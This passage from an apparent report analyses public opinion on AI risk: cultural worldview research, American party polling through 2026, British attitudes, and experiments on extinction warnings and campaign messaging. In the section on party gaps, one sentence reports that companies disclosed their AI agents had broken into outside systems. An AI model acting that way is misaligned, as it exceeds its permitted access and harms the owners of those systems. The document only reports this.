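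The effect was small, however. The two groups differed by 0.24 on a scale from 1 to 4, so most of their members had overlapping opinions. The informed half of the comparison averaged only about 90 people per type, and Kahan and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find a significant difference in the expected direction. The results also don't fit the theory perfectly, because hierarchical communitarians ended up with the least favorable view, so respect for rank did not by itself make people trust the technology.

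The gap looks far larger in Kahan's chart of the published version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), but the chart shows a statistical model's predictions for people with particular combinations of values, not shares of actual respondents. The model predicts that 86% of informed hierarchical individualists and 23% of informed egalitarian communitarians would rate the benefits above the risks.

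The experiment gave better evidence against the idea that information makes people more favorable to nanotechnology. People who had not heard of it were no more positive on average after reading about it. People who already knew about it were also less worried about guns, nuclear power and mad cow disease, and learning about nanotechnology could hardly have caused that. They were probably people who worry little about technology and enjoy reading about it. A similar problem affects claims that familiarity with AI, or with AI safety research, changes how worried people are.

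### Science literacy and climate change

If people disagree about a risk because they don't understand it, those who know the most science should disagree the least. In *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy* (2012), Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested this prediction with a representative sample of 1,540 Americans in January 2010. Respondents rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. They also answered eight questions on basic science, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and 14 problems that tested their ability to work with numbers.

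According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, knowledge made almost no difference overall to people's concern about climate change. Less concerned people averaged 12.6 correct answers out of 22, and more concerned people averaged 12.3. Ratings of the risk differed greatly by worldview, averaging 7.4 among egalitarian communitarians and 3.15 among hierarchical individualists.

The gap was widest among people with the highest science-literacy scores, but it was nearly as wide among those with the lowest. Concern rose slightly with scores among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell slightly among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The published estimates imply a gap of about 4.7 points between typical members of the two groups with low scores, and about 5.6 points between those with high scores. Allowing the effect of worldviews to vary with knowledge explained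 only about 0.3% more of the variation in concern.

Kahan and colleagues suggest that people gain more from agreeing with their group than from being right. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about climate change may lose friends. People who are good with evidence can use that skill to defend what their group believes. Kahan and colleagues call this explanation provisional and say it needs experimental testing.

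The same pattern could have more ordinary causes. People who do well on tests may answer survey questions more carefully, which makes any real correlation look stronger. They may also follow politics more closely and know which beliefs usually go together, as Converse argued in his work on belief constraint.

The same respondents also rated nuclear power, which is probably a closer comparison for AI. Worldviews explained 29% of the variation in concern about climate change beyond what test scores explained, but only 6% for nuclear power. High scorers of both types saw less nuclear risk than low scorers did. This difference was larger among hierarchical individualists, so the gap between the types was still wider at high scores. Knowledge can therefore reduce fear in both groups even as the gap between them grows.

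Even on climate change, the two most opposed types were too close together to form separate peaks in the distribution. Relative to the spread within each type, they were roughly 1.5 standard deviations apart, below the threshold of two for separate peaks. In the model, the other two types also fall between them.

### Worldviews and support for AI

In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) applied these ideas to AI. In spring 2021, they surveyed 3,524 American adults, matched to the population on age, gender, race and region, and 425 students finishing a graduate AI course at Georgia Tech. They treat the students as experts. Most of the students worked in computing, but only 12% worked directly in AI.

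The survey measured individualism and egalitarianism with items adapted from Kahan's scales. It also measured risk aversion (a general dislike of taking chances) and techno-skepticism (a distrust of new technology and of the people who profit from it). Respondents then gave their opinions on AI in general and on six uses: predicting crime, automating work, diagnosing disease, driving cars, personalizing news and products, and controlling weapons. Before giving their opinion on each use, they read one argument for it and one against.

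Individualism predicted more support for using AI, as it does for most technologies, and techno-skepticism predicted less. Egalitarianism and risk aversion also tended to predict more support, which was surprising because they usually go with suspicion of new technology. The direction of each relationship was mostly the same across the six uses.

The table gives the share of variation in the public's opinions that the statistical model explained, first without the four values and then with them. Both versions of the model included personal characteristics such as age, income and political orientation.

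| Opinion | Without the four values | With the four values |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 13% | 27% |
| AI will benefit society | 11% | 26% |
| AI should be carefully managed | 9% | 24% |
| The government should regulate AI | 8% | 20% |
| AI should be used | 46% | 47% |

Values also affect support for AI indirectly, by changing how much benefit people expect from it. The last row leaves out this indirect effect because the model used expected benefits as a separate predictor. About half of the combined effect of values and personal characteristics on support for use went through expected benefits.

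Support for government regulation of AI had little to do with whether people expected to benefit from AI. Political orientation and individualism mattered more, which suggests that many people were applying a general view of government to AI. Students and the public supported regulation almost equally, although students rated the use of AI 1.17 points more favorably on a five-point scale.

The unexpected result for egalitarianism may partly reflect a tendency among some respondents to agree with any statement. In pilot tests, Kahan's mix of positively and negatively worded items proved unreliable, so O'Shaughnessy and colleagues kept only the positively worded ones. These respondents would then score high on both individualism and egalitarianism, and might also agree that AI should be used. Excluding inattentive respondents gave similar results, but it wouldn't remove attentive people who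 tend to agree.

A second study, which used a different method, makes it less likely that this explanation is complete. Livingston (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Aversion in Public Policy*, asked 834 Americans how well each of four descriptions of an outlook on life fitted them. He assigned each person to the outlook they rated highest and left out those with ties, so agreeing with everything doesn't push a person toward any one category. He predicted that egalitarians and fatalists would be the most averse to AI.

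Egalitarians were the least averse to AI. Fatalists scored 0.17 points higher than egalitarians on the aversion index, and individualists and hierarchists both scored 0.13 points higher, though the figure for hierarchists could easily be due to chance. These differences are about a fifth or a quarter of a standard deviation. The white male effect didn't appear as expected either. White respondents were more averse to AI than Black respondents by 0.28 points, a larger difference than any between the ways of life.

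### Why the theory makes no clear prediction about AI

Cultural theory explained attitudes toward pollution well because pollution clearly came from factories owned by businesses, and the remedy was regulation. But the same worldview can give people reasons both to fear AI and to approve of it.

| Worldview | Reasons to fear AI | Reasons to welcome or tolerate it |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | A few companies gain wealth and power | Machines might treat people more equally than human superiors do |
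| Hierarchical | Machines threaten human rank and authority | AI can help police, armies and officials keep order |
| Individualist | AI outside anyone's control, or a state that uses AI to watch people | Innovation and personal gain; warnings invite regulation |
| Fatalist | Powerful strangers will impose it whatever happens | Worrying won't change anything |

For egalitarians, the available evidence favors the right-hand column, at least for ordinary uses. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that people may see automated decisions as a check on unfair hierarchies. Publicity about biased systems might change that impression. Among the students, who knew more about AI, egalitarianism already predicted less support for AI weapons, whereas among the public it predicted more.

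There is less evidence on hierarchists. If egalitarianism predicts support for AI, people at the hierarchical end of that scale must be less supportive. They may fear that machines will upset the human order, but neither study included questions about people's reasons. Politically conservative respondents supported AI less in general but were more favorable toward its use in predicting crime and controlling weapons, where it would strengthen established authority. This pattern supports the explanation only indirectly, because conservatism is not the same as a preference for hierarchy.

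In the larger study, individualism was associated with support for AI, as the theory predicts. In Livingston's study, individualists were somewhat more averse than egalitarians. The results are compatible because egalitarianism also predicted support in the larger study, and Livingston compared the groups only with one another. Neither result shows how an individualist would weigh a loss of control over AI against the regulation needed to prevent it.

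The evidence on everyday AI is of limited help in understanding attitudes toward catastrophic risk. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked whether AI should be used, managed and regulated, but not whether it might cause extinction or escape human control. An egalitarian could welcome AI in hospitals and still fear that a few companies will build a system nobody can stop. If the theory is right, reactions to such a warning should depend on whom it blames. A warning about reckless corporations should appeal to egalitarians, and one about governments building AI to watch everyone should appeal to individualists, even if the technical danger is identical. If both warnings circulate, there could be worried people in every group and no consistent relation between worldviews and fear of catastrophe.

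Other attitudes may predict concern about AI more directly. *Ingredients of "a confusing cocktail"* (Li, Zheng and Xu, 2025) compared trust, coping with threats, media use and knowledge as explanations of opinion in a survey of 981 Americans, and found that trust was the strongest predictor. The comparison didn't include worldviews, which may influence whom people trust, so it doesn't show that trust matters more than worldviews do. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) also connects concern about AI with trust in science and with a preference for precaution over unrestricted innovation.

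### Objections to worldview research

Worldviews usually leave most disagreement unexplained. They accounted for 6% of the variation in concern about nuclear power, and the four values in the AI study added 12 percentage points to the explained variation in views on government regulation. Kahan replies that worldviews still predict many risk perceptions better than education, income, personality or political ideology does. Answers to a single survey question also contain a good deal of noise that nothing could predict. Both points are fair, but worldviews can be the best predictor available and still be a poor guide to what any one person thinks.

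These explanations may also be circular. If people who say that the government interferes too much also oppose government regulation of AI, the first opinion hardly explains the second. The techno-skepticism scale has the same problem, since one of its statements is that "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". Some of the 12 points for regulation must come from such overlap.

The nanotechnology experiment partly answers this criticism. Groups with different worldviews had similar opinions before they read the balanced information, so the scales did not already contain an opinion about nanotechnology. In the climate study, the average hierarchical individualist was only "slightly conservative" and leaned Republican, yet the gap in concern between worldviews was larger than the one that party and ideology predicted between conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats. This suggests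 that worldviews are more than party loyalty. But a scale built from 12 statements may also measure a person's politics more precisely than party and ideology labels do.

Even a strong effect of worldviews wouldn't prove that people reason in order to protect their identity. Suppose two people read the same balanced text about a new material. A woman who distrusts chemical companies because they have misled the public before may reasonably give more weight to the paragraph on risks than a man who has seen earlier health scares come to nothing. Their opinions would move apart, as the participants' opinions did in the nanotechnology experiment, even if neither of them cared what their friends think.

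Some cultural theorists doubt that worldviews belong to individuals. Steve Rayner argued that institutions supply them, so the same person may reason like a hierarchist in the office and an egalitarian at a neighborhood meeting. Kahan replies that people's beliefs about climate change seem too stable to depend on setting in this way. He proposes moving people at random between settings to test whether their risk perceptions change, and says he knows of no one who has tried it. If Rayner were right, AI engineers surveyed at work might give different answers than they would at home.

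The scales also transfer poorly between countries. In *Navigating the Cultural Maze*, Borozdina, Tumlison and colleagues (2024) gave 558 people in Arkansas and 1,374 in Seoul a 12-statement alternative to Kahan's scales, with three statements for each of the four ways of life. Answers to the hierarchy statements were passably consistent with one another in Arkansas (Cronbach's alpha of 0.68) but much less so in Seoul (0.36). People in Seoul who agreed that society is in trouble because people disobey authority did not reliably agree with the other two hierarchy statements.

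Individualism predicted less concern about the environment in Arkansas but more in Seoul. Together with age, gender, education and income, the four ways of life explained 12% to 23% of the variation in three attitudes in Arkansas and 3% to 15% in Seoul.

Kahan accepts that his survey items would probably work poorly outside the United States. He developed them with Americans, and a statement about "welfare cheats" may mean little to a Swede or a Brazilian. He thinks the underlying differences in values could exist everywhere, but that each country needs its own questions to detect them and that the risks people argue about will vary with their history. This is reasonable, but it lets researchers keep changing the questions until the theory appears to work. In a fair test in Seoul, researchers would write new statements about hierarchy and confirm that people answer them consistently before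 checking whether the answers predict fear of AI.

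## Party differences in concern about AI

Most American pollsters record which party people support, so it is easy to check how closely concern about AI lines up with party. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The gap is fairly new, since Republicans were the more concerned party in 2023. The parties' views could still overlap a great deal.

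### How far apart the parties are

The Economist/YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,401 registered voters between September 18 and 21, and 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans answered "very serious". Suppose worry about AI follows a bell curve with the same spread in each party, and everyone above a certain level of worry gives that answer. The Democratic average is then 0.08 standard deviations above that level and the Republican average is 0.55 below it, a gap of about 0.63 standard deviations.

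The Democratic and Republican curves cross halfway between the two averages, about 0.31 standard deviations from each. Roughly 38% of each party is on the other party's side of that midpoint, so the distributions overlap by about 75%. Guessing a voter's side of the midpoint from party alone would be right 62% of the time. The combined distribution would have two peaks only if the averages were more than two standard deviations apart. With 53% of Democrats answering "very serious", a gap that large would mean that fewer than 3% of Republicans gave the same answer.

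A single percentage isn't enough to confirm that opinion follows a bell curve, and Republicans could be split between a very worried minority and an indifferent majority. Some of the other 71% of Republicans may think the risks are real but less than very serious. With about 500 voters from each party, the gap would have a margin of error of about six points before weighting, which puts the party averages roughly 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations apart.

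A second poll, taken a few days later, gave nearly the same result with a different question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that majorities of both parties, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, chose "too fast" in the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults. By the same calculation, the parties were 0.61 standard deviations apart.

### Whether the gap is growing

Pew has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. In both 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned than excited, according to the newsletter Tech Brew (2025). By June 2025 the parties were level. Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) shows that concern had fallen nine points among Republicans since 2023 and risen five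 among Democrats.

Other pollsters also found small gaps over the following year. In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues asked 2,519 adults how risky AI would be for society and found almost no difference between the parties (*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In March 2026, YouGov found Democrats nine points more concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. That summer, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found Democrats only five points more likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on the country.

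The table lists these results with the two September polls. A positive distance means that Democrats were more worried.

| Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 46% | 59% | −0.33 |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 0.03 |
| October 2025 | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 48.7% | 47.0% | 0.04 |
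| March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 0.23 |
| June–July 2026 | AI will have a negative effect on the United States | 41% | 36% | 0.13 |
| September 2026 | AI risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 0.63 |
| September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 0.61 |

Democrats have clearly become the more worried party, but the size of the change is less certain than the table suggests, because only the Pew rows repeat a question. Part of the jump in September could come from question wording. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases but fears a disaster might expect equal good and bad effects overall and still call the risks very serious. Pew and Annenberg also count independents who lean toward a party as members of it, which probably narrows the gap because leaners are less committed.

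The most useful evidence on catastrophic risk comes from YouGov's repeated question about AI ending humanity. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried about this. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The gap grew from almost nothing to about 0.43 standard deviations, though the two groups' distributions still overlap by about 83%. This counts as polarization, even though only liberals moved. The change between the parties could have been smaller, since some Democrats are moderate or conservative.

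Republicans became less concerned about AI in daily life between 2023 and 2025, but conservatives were as worried about extinction from AI in 2026 as they had been in 2023. The Washington Times (2026) reports a survey from that spring in which 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Some Republicans may have come to like the AI they use while remaining as afraid of a future superintelligence as before.

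Annenberg's two 2026 surveys show no sign that the party gap had widened by July. The center interviewed 1,241 people in both February–March and June–July. The gap in expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from seven points to five. The gap in opposition to new data centers nearby went from 18 points to 15, as opposition rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. Strong opposition, however, rose faster among Democrats. Each of these gaps has a margin of error of roughly seven points, so the surveys could easily have missed a small change in either direction.

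People's answers were also fairly stable. Their expectations of AI's effect on the country correlated at 0.64 between the two surveys, which would be impossible if most people had answered at random. If the gap did widen in 2026, much of the change probably came after July, when companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems and the argument over slowing AI down became more prominent.

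Growing concern among young adults explains little of the shift between the parties. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while the share among all adults was 52% in both years. If young adults made up 25% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans, their growing concern would widen the party gap by only one or two points.

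Differences in experience with AI don't explain much either. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users, a much larger difference than the one between the parties. But 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were heavy users, so use could hardly have produced a party gap. Use varies more by ideology. YouGov (2026) found that 28% of very conservative people and 18% of very liberal people used AI regularly. But even a ten-point difference in heavy use would account for only two or three points of a gap in concern.

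### Concern, regulation and trust in leaders

The size of the party gap depends heavily on whether a question is about AI, the government or particular politicians. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked all three kinds in its February–March survey. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) includes a comparison of Kamala Harris with Donald Trump.

| Answer, February–March 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
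|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a negative effect on the United States | 45% | 38% | 7 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Harris would have done better than Trump on AI regulation | 73% | 8% | 65 |

The 24-point gap on regulation is hard to interpret, because people who say the government has done too little are partly judging the Trump administration. Conservatives may also be more reluctant to regulate anything, which would fit O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' results. Even so, most Republicans thought the government had done too little, and that share rose to 58% by the summer.

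People who are more concerned about AI are more likely to support regulating it. Among those who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little, but so did 43% of those who expected it to be very positive.

The gap in concern also varies by harm. In Annenberg's summer survey, Democrats were 21 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to be bad for the environment and 16 points more likely to expect it to be bad for jobs. The gap on privacy was only nine points, with large majorities of both parties expecting harm. In the earlier survey, 57% of each party expected AI to help medical research. The widest gap is on the environment, which the parties disagreed about long before AI became an issue. Similarly, the research group Clearer Thinking found in October 2025 that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on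 overall concern about AI, but that conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination.

In the AP-NORC poll that Labow describes, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans called it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation. They differed more on environmental harm and on competing with other countries. A Republican and a Democrat could therefore both want people to stay in control of AI but disagree about whether the country can slow down without falling too far behind others.

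Trust in regulators has tracked which party holds the White House more closely than concern about AI has. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares a 2024 survey, taken during Joe Biden's presidency, with one from February 2026, about a year into Donald Trump's second term.

| Little or no confidence in | Democrats, 2024 | Republicans, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2026 |
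|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 70% | 74% | 61% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 60% | 65% | 53% |

The party gap on government regulation reversed, from 16 points in one direction to 13 points in the other. The share of all Americans with little or no confidence in companies was 59% in both years, even though a 12-point gap opened between the parties.

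People appear to judge the regulator as well as the technology. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, but only 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and a third trusted the European Union.

Neither party has gained much from these doubts. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party would do a good job.

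### How leaders' signals can create a party gap

Most people have little time to study AI policy, so they may adopt the position of a politician they already trust. If Republican leaders call warnings about AI an obstacle to beating China and Democratic leaders repeat those warnings, voters can learn which view belongs to which party, as Converse's work would suggest. Some will adopt their own leaders' view, and others will reject a view because the opposing party's leaders hold it. The social pressure Kahan describes could then keep people from changing their minds. This is unlikely if both parties' leaders say the same thing, or if voters don't notice that the leaders disagree.

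A large gap between the parties can arise even if only a minority of voters follow their leaders. Suppose Democratic leaders call AI risks very serious, Republican leaders deny it, and 24% of each party's voters adopt their leaders' view. Among the remaining three-quarters of voters, suppose 38% in each party think the risks are very serious. Then 29% of Republicans (0.76 × 38%) and 53% of Democrats (the same 29% plus the 24% who follow their leaders) would give that answer, matching the September poll. If only Republican leaders had taken a position, about 45% of Republicans would have had to follow it to lower the share of Republicans giving that answer from 53% to 29%.

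In early 2026 many voters had not yet connected AI with either party. In Annenberg's February–March survey, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump on AI regulation, compared with only 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans on immigration. The political scientist Matt Levendusky said that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do".

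By the fall, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Trump objected that this would give China an advantage. Data centers had also become a prominent issue in major races before the midterm elections.

These signals don't divide neatly by party. Trump's position gives Republicans a reason to see calls for a slowdown as a threat to the country, but the people calling for one include company executives as well as Democrats. Voters may not take much guidance from those executives, since Quinnipiac University found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Trump's influence on the subject may also be limited, since 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. His opposition to a slowdown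 could even give people who dislike him a reason to support one.

The timing of the party gap fits the explanation that people followed their leaders' signals, but other evidence is less clear. If Trump had persuaded conservatives that AI was safe, their worry about extinction should have fallen, yet it barely changed between 2023 and 2026. He may still have kept it from rising as it did among liberals. Alternatively, liberals may have become more afraid because they didn't trust the new administration to control AI. Their fear would then reflect who was in power, even if no Democratic leader had told them to worry, and it might fade under a Democratic president.

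An experiment could separate these explanations better than another poll. Researchers could describe the same AI safety rule to everyone, then randomly assign participants to hear that Republican leaders support it, that Democratic leaders support it, or nothing about who supports it. A wider party gap among those who heard a party label would show that labels can change support for the rule. Asking participants how likely they think a catastrophe is would show whether the labels also affect beliefs about the danger.

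### Comparison with climate science

Opinions on climate change align more closely with politics than opinions on AI do. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used surveys of a national probability panel of American adults, conducted between 2023 and 2025, to compare views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents rated each group on credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct errors, and benefit to society.

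People viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. But political ideology and media habits predicted views of AI scientists much less well than views of the other two groups. Ideology and views of the scientists also explained less of the variation in support for federal funding of AI research than in support for funding climate research or scientific research in general.

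Ideology might predict views of AI scientists poorly because many people know little about them and answer partly at random. But those views did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025 as AI became more common, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*.

Dror Walter, the lead author, concluded that AI had not become politicized in the United States, "at least not yet". The study ended before the large party gaps of September 2026. It also measured opinions about scientists, which can differ from opinions about the danger itself. In Kahan and colleagues' climate survey of 2010, the two most opposed worldview types were about 1.5 standard deviations apart on the risk of climate change. That gap is more than twice the one between the parties on AI in September 2026, but part of the difference arises because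 worldview types are narrower groups than parties.

### Political values in Britain

British evidence from 2025 shows that people can disagree along political lines about uses of AI while largely agreeing about regulation. In *BSA 42*, a chapter of the British Social Attitudes series, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) measured people's values instead of their party. They compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian third. For each use of AI, they subtracted a person's concern from the benefit that person perceived, giving a score from −3 to 3.

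| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Deciding who qualifies for welfare | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Assessing cancer risk | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

The largest differences concern state power over individuals, which people with different political values already argue about. Left and right differed less over AI's benefits than over its dangers. For example, about 36% of the left and 35% of the right thought mental health chatbots would be beneficial, but 68% of the left and 59% of the right were concerned about them. People on the left were also more worried about job losses for every use where the survey offered that answer.

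76% of the left and 70% of the right said that laws restricting and guiding AI would make them more comfortable with it. The figure for libertarians was 77%, ten points higher than for authoritarians. Income and digital skills were more strongly related to these answers than political values were. The question understates support for such laws among people already comfortable with AI, because they could favor the laws but have no reason to say that laws would make them more comfortable.

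The British gap on regulation is much smaller than the American one, even though Sippy and colleagues left out the middle third of people, which should make differences look larger. Americans were asked to judge what their government has done, so the wording may explain part of the contrast. None of the eight AI uses in the British study involved extinction or a permanent loss of control.

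## Communicating alignment concerns without polarizing them

The party gap in concern about AI was still modest in 2026, so the way people explain alignment could affect whether it grows. A message can persuade people on average and still widen the gap. Suppose there are equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and 50% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans worry about losing control of AI. A video then raises the overall share by 10 points. If it adds 10 points in each party, the gap stays at 10 points, but if it adds 20 among Democrats and none among Republicans, the gap grows to 30.

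### Four effects to measure separately

A message can change what people believe, make the issue more important to them, move them to act, or drive groups apart. Its effect on one of these is a poor guide to its effect on the others. Many voters in Jain's poll thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI among their top issues, so convincing more people of the danger wouldn't necessarily make AI a priority for them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) cites research in other fields where effects on attitudes and behavior did not match. People who say a message would make them sign a petition may not sign one.

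To tell whether a message drives groups apart, researchers have to compare its effects across parties or worldviews. They have to randomly assign people within each group to see the message or not, calculate the effect in each group, and subtract one effect from the other. The overall average can hide the difference, as it did in Kahan and colleagues' nanotechnology experiment, where two groups moved in opposite directions.

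This comparison needs a much larger sample than a test of whether the message works. If 2,000 people take part and half see the message, the margin of error for its effect on a percentage near 50% is about 4.4 points. If half the participants belong to each party, the margin for the difference between the two parties' effects is about 8.8 points. Reducing that margin to 4.4 points would take 8,000 people. An experiment can therefore be large enough to show that a message persuades people but far too small to rule out polarization. Field's reading experiment was too small for either purpose.

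### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

The editors of *Nature* were among the critics who said that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. As *Big bang, low bar* recounts, they urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether such talk makes people less worried about present harms.

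The researchers ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, a paid survey panel, in samples balanced for ideology and gender. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

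Participants then rated statements about AI's existential risks, immediate harms and benefits, judging how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table gives the estimated effects of reading about existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted their significance tests for the number of comparisons.

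| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Significant after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI could cause existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI could cause existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI could cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI could cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI could cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
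| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Reading headlines about extinction made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing it, by about 7% of the length of the scale in the first experiment. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms were also positive, so the headlines may have made AI seem slightly more dangerous in general. The one negative estimate fits the charge that talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms, but it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

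These results are good evidence that starting to worry about extinction doesn't make readers stop worrying about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about priorities, because people could raise one rating without lowering another. A reader might remain just as concerned about bias but donate to an organization that works on extinction. The experiments also measured reactions to a handful of headlines, while the critics objected to years of coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is careful to say only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

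The charge also concerns institutions. A government could put its best staff on extinction risk and leave too few to investigate biased hiring software, even if every voter still cared about bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence about individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

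One argument is that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) explains that proving this takes several steps. The talk has to cause the investment, and the investment has to reduce the effort that goes into addressing present harms. A simpler explanation for why the talk and the investment occur together is that ChatGPT caused both. Budgets and staffing records could help settle the matter, but a survey of readers can't.

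Hoes and Gilardi's article compares people who saw different headlines but doesn't compare the effects on liberals and conservatives, so it doesn't show whether extinction warnings polarize.

### Which themes make people say they would act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, argues that warnings about extinction have failed to produce a public movement, and that campaigners should instead start with harms people can imagine in their own lives. The researchers, who work for the Seismic Foundation and other organizations, surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, to find out which messages would do the most to move them to act, for example by putting their name to a petition or writing to a representative.

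The test covered 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least motivating message in each. A typical message appeared about 3,500 times across the survey. A score of zero means people picked a message as most motivating about as often as least motivating.

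Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

This method makes people choose between messages, so they can't call every one persuasive. But it only produces a ranking, so the existential risk message could come last and still be effective. For example, the lowest-ranked message might persuade 30% of readers to sign a petition and the highest-ranked 40%. The study had no control group that saw no message, and it didn't give participants the chance to sign anything.

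Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. One unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and without it the theme scored about zero. A better explanation of loss of control might have improved the score for existential risk. The researchers' own focus groups also give some reason to doubt the winning theme, because participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them with political action. Many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

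The same paper identifies two especially promising audiences, using a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents answered 15 questions by placing themselves between two opposed statements, and the researchers clustered them into 20 segments based on their answers. Extrapolating to the five countries' populations, the researchers estimate that there are 20.2 million "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and 31.2 million "World Guardians".

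Tech-Positive Urbanites are avid users of AI who often have mid-level white-collar jobs. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to think AI could soon do almost everything in their job. World Guardians tend to be older, wealthier and socially progressive. They worry about future generations and about AI decisions in war, and 60% think there is too little regulation of AI.

The researchers selected these segments partly because their members already worried about aspects of AI and were more politically active than other people. That makes them sensible targets for a campaign, but it doesn't show that a message changes their minds. World Guardians also feel their jobs are relatively safe, so the theme that did best in the American test may not be the best one for them. And if a campaign recruits mostly socially progressive people, conservatives may come to see AI safety as a progressive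 cause. The study was designed to find people who would act, and its recommendation could increase both action and polarization.

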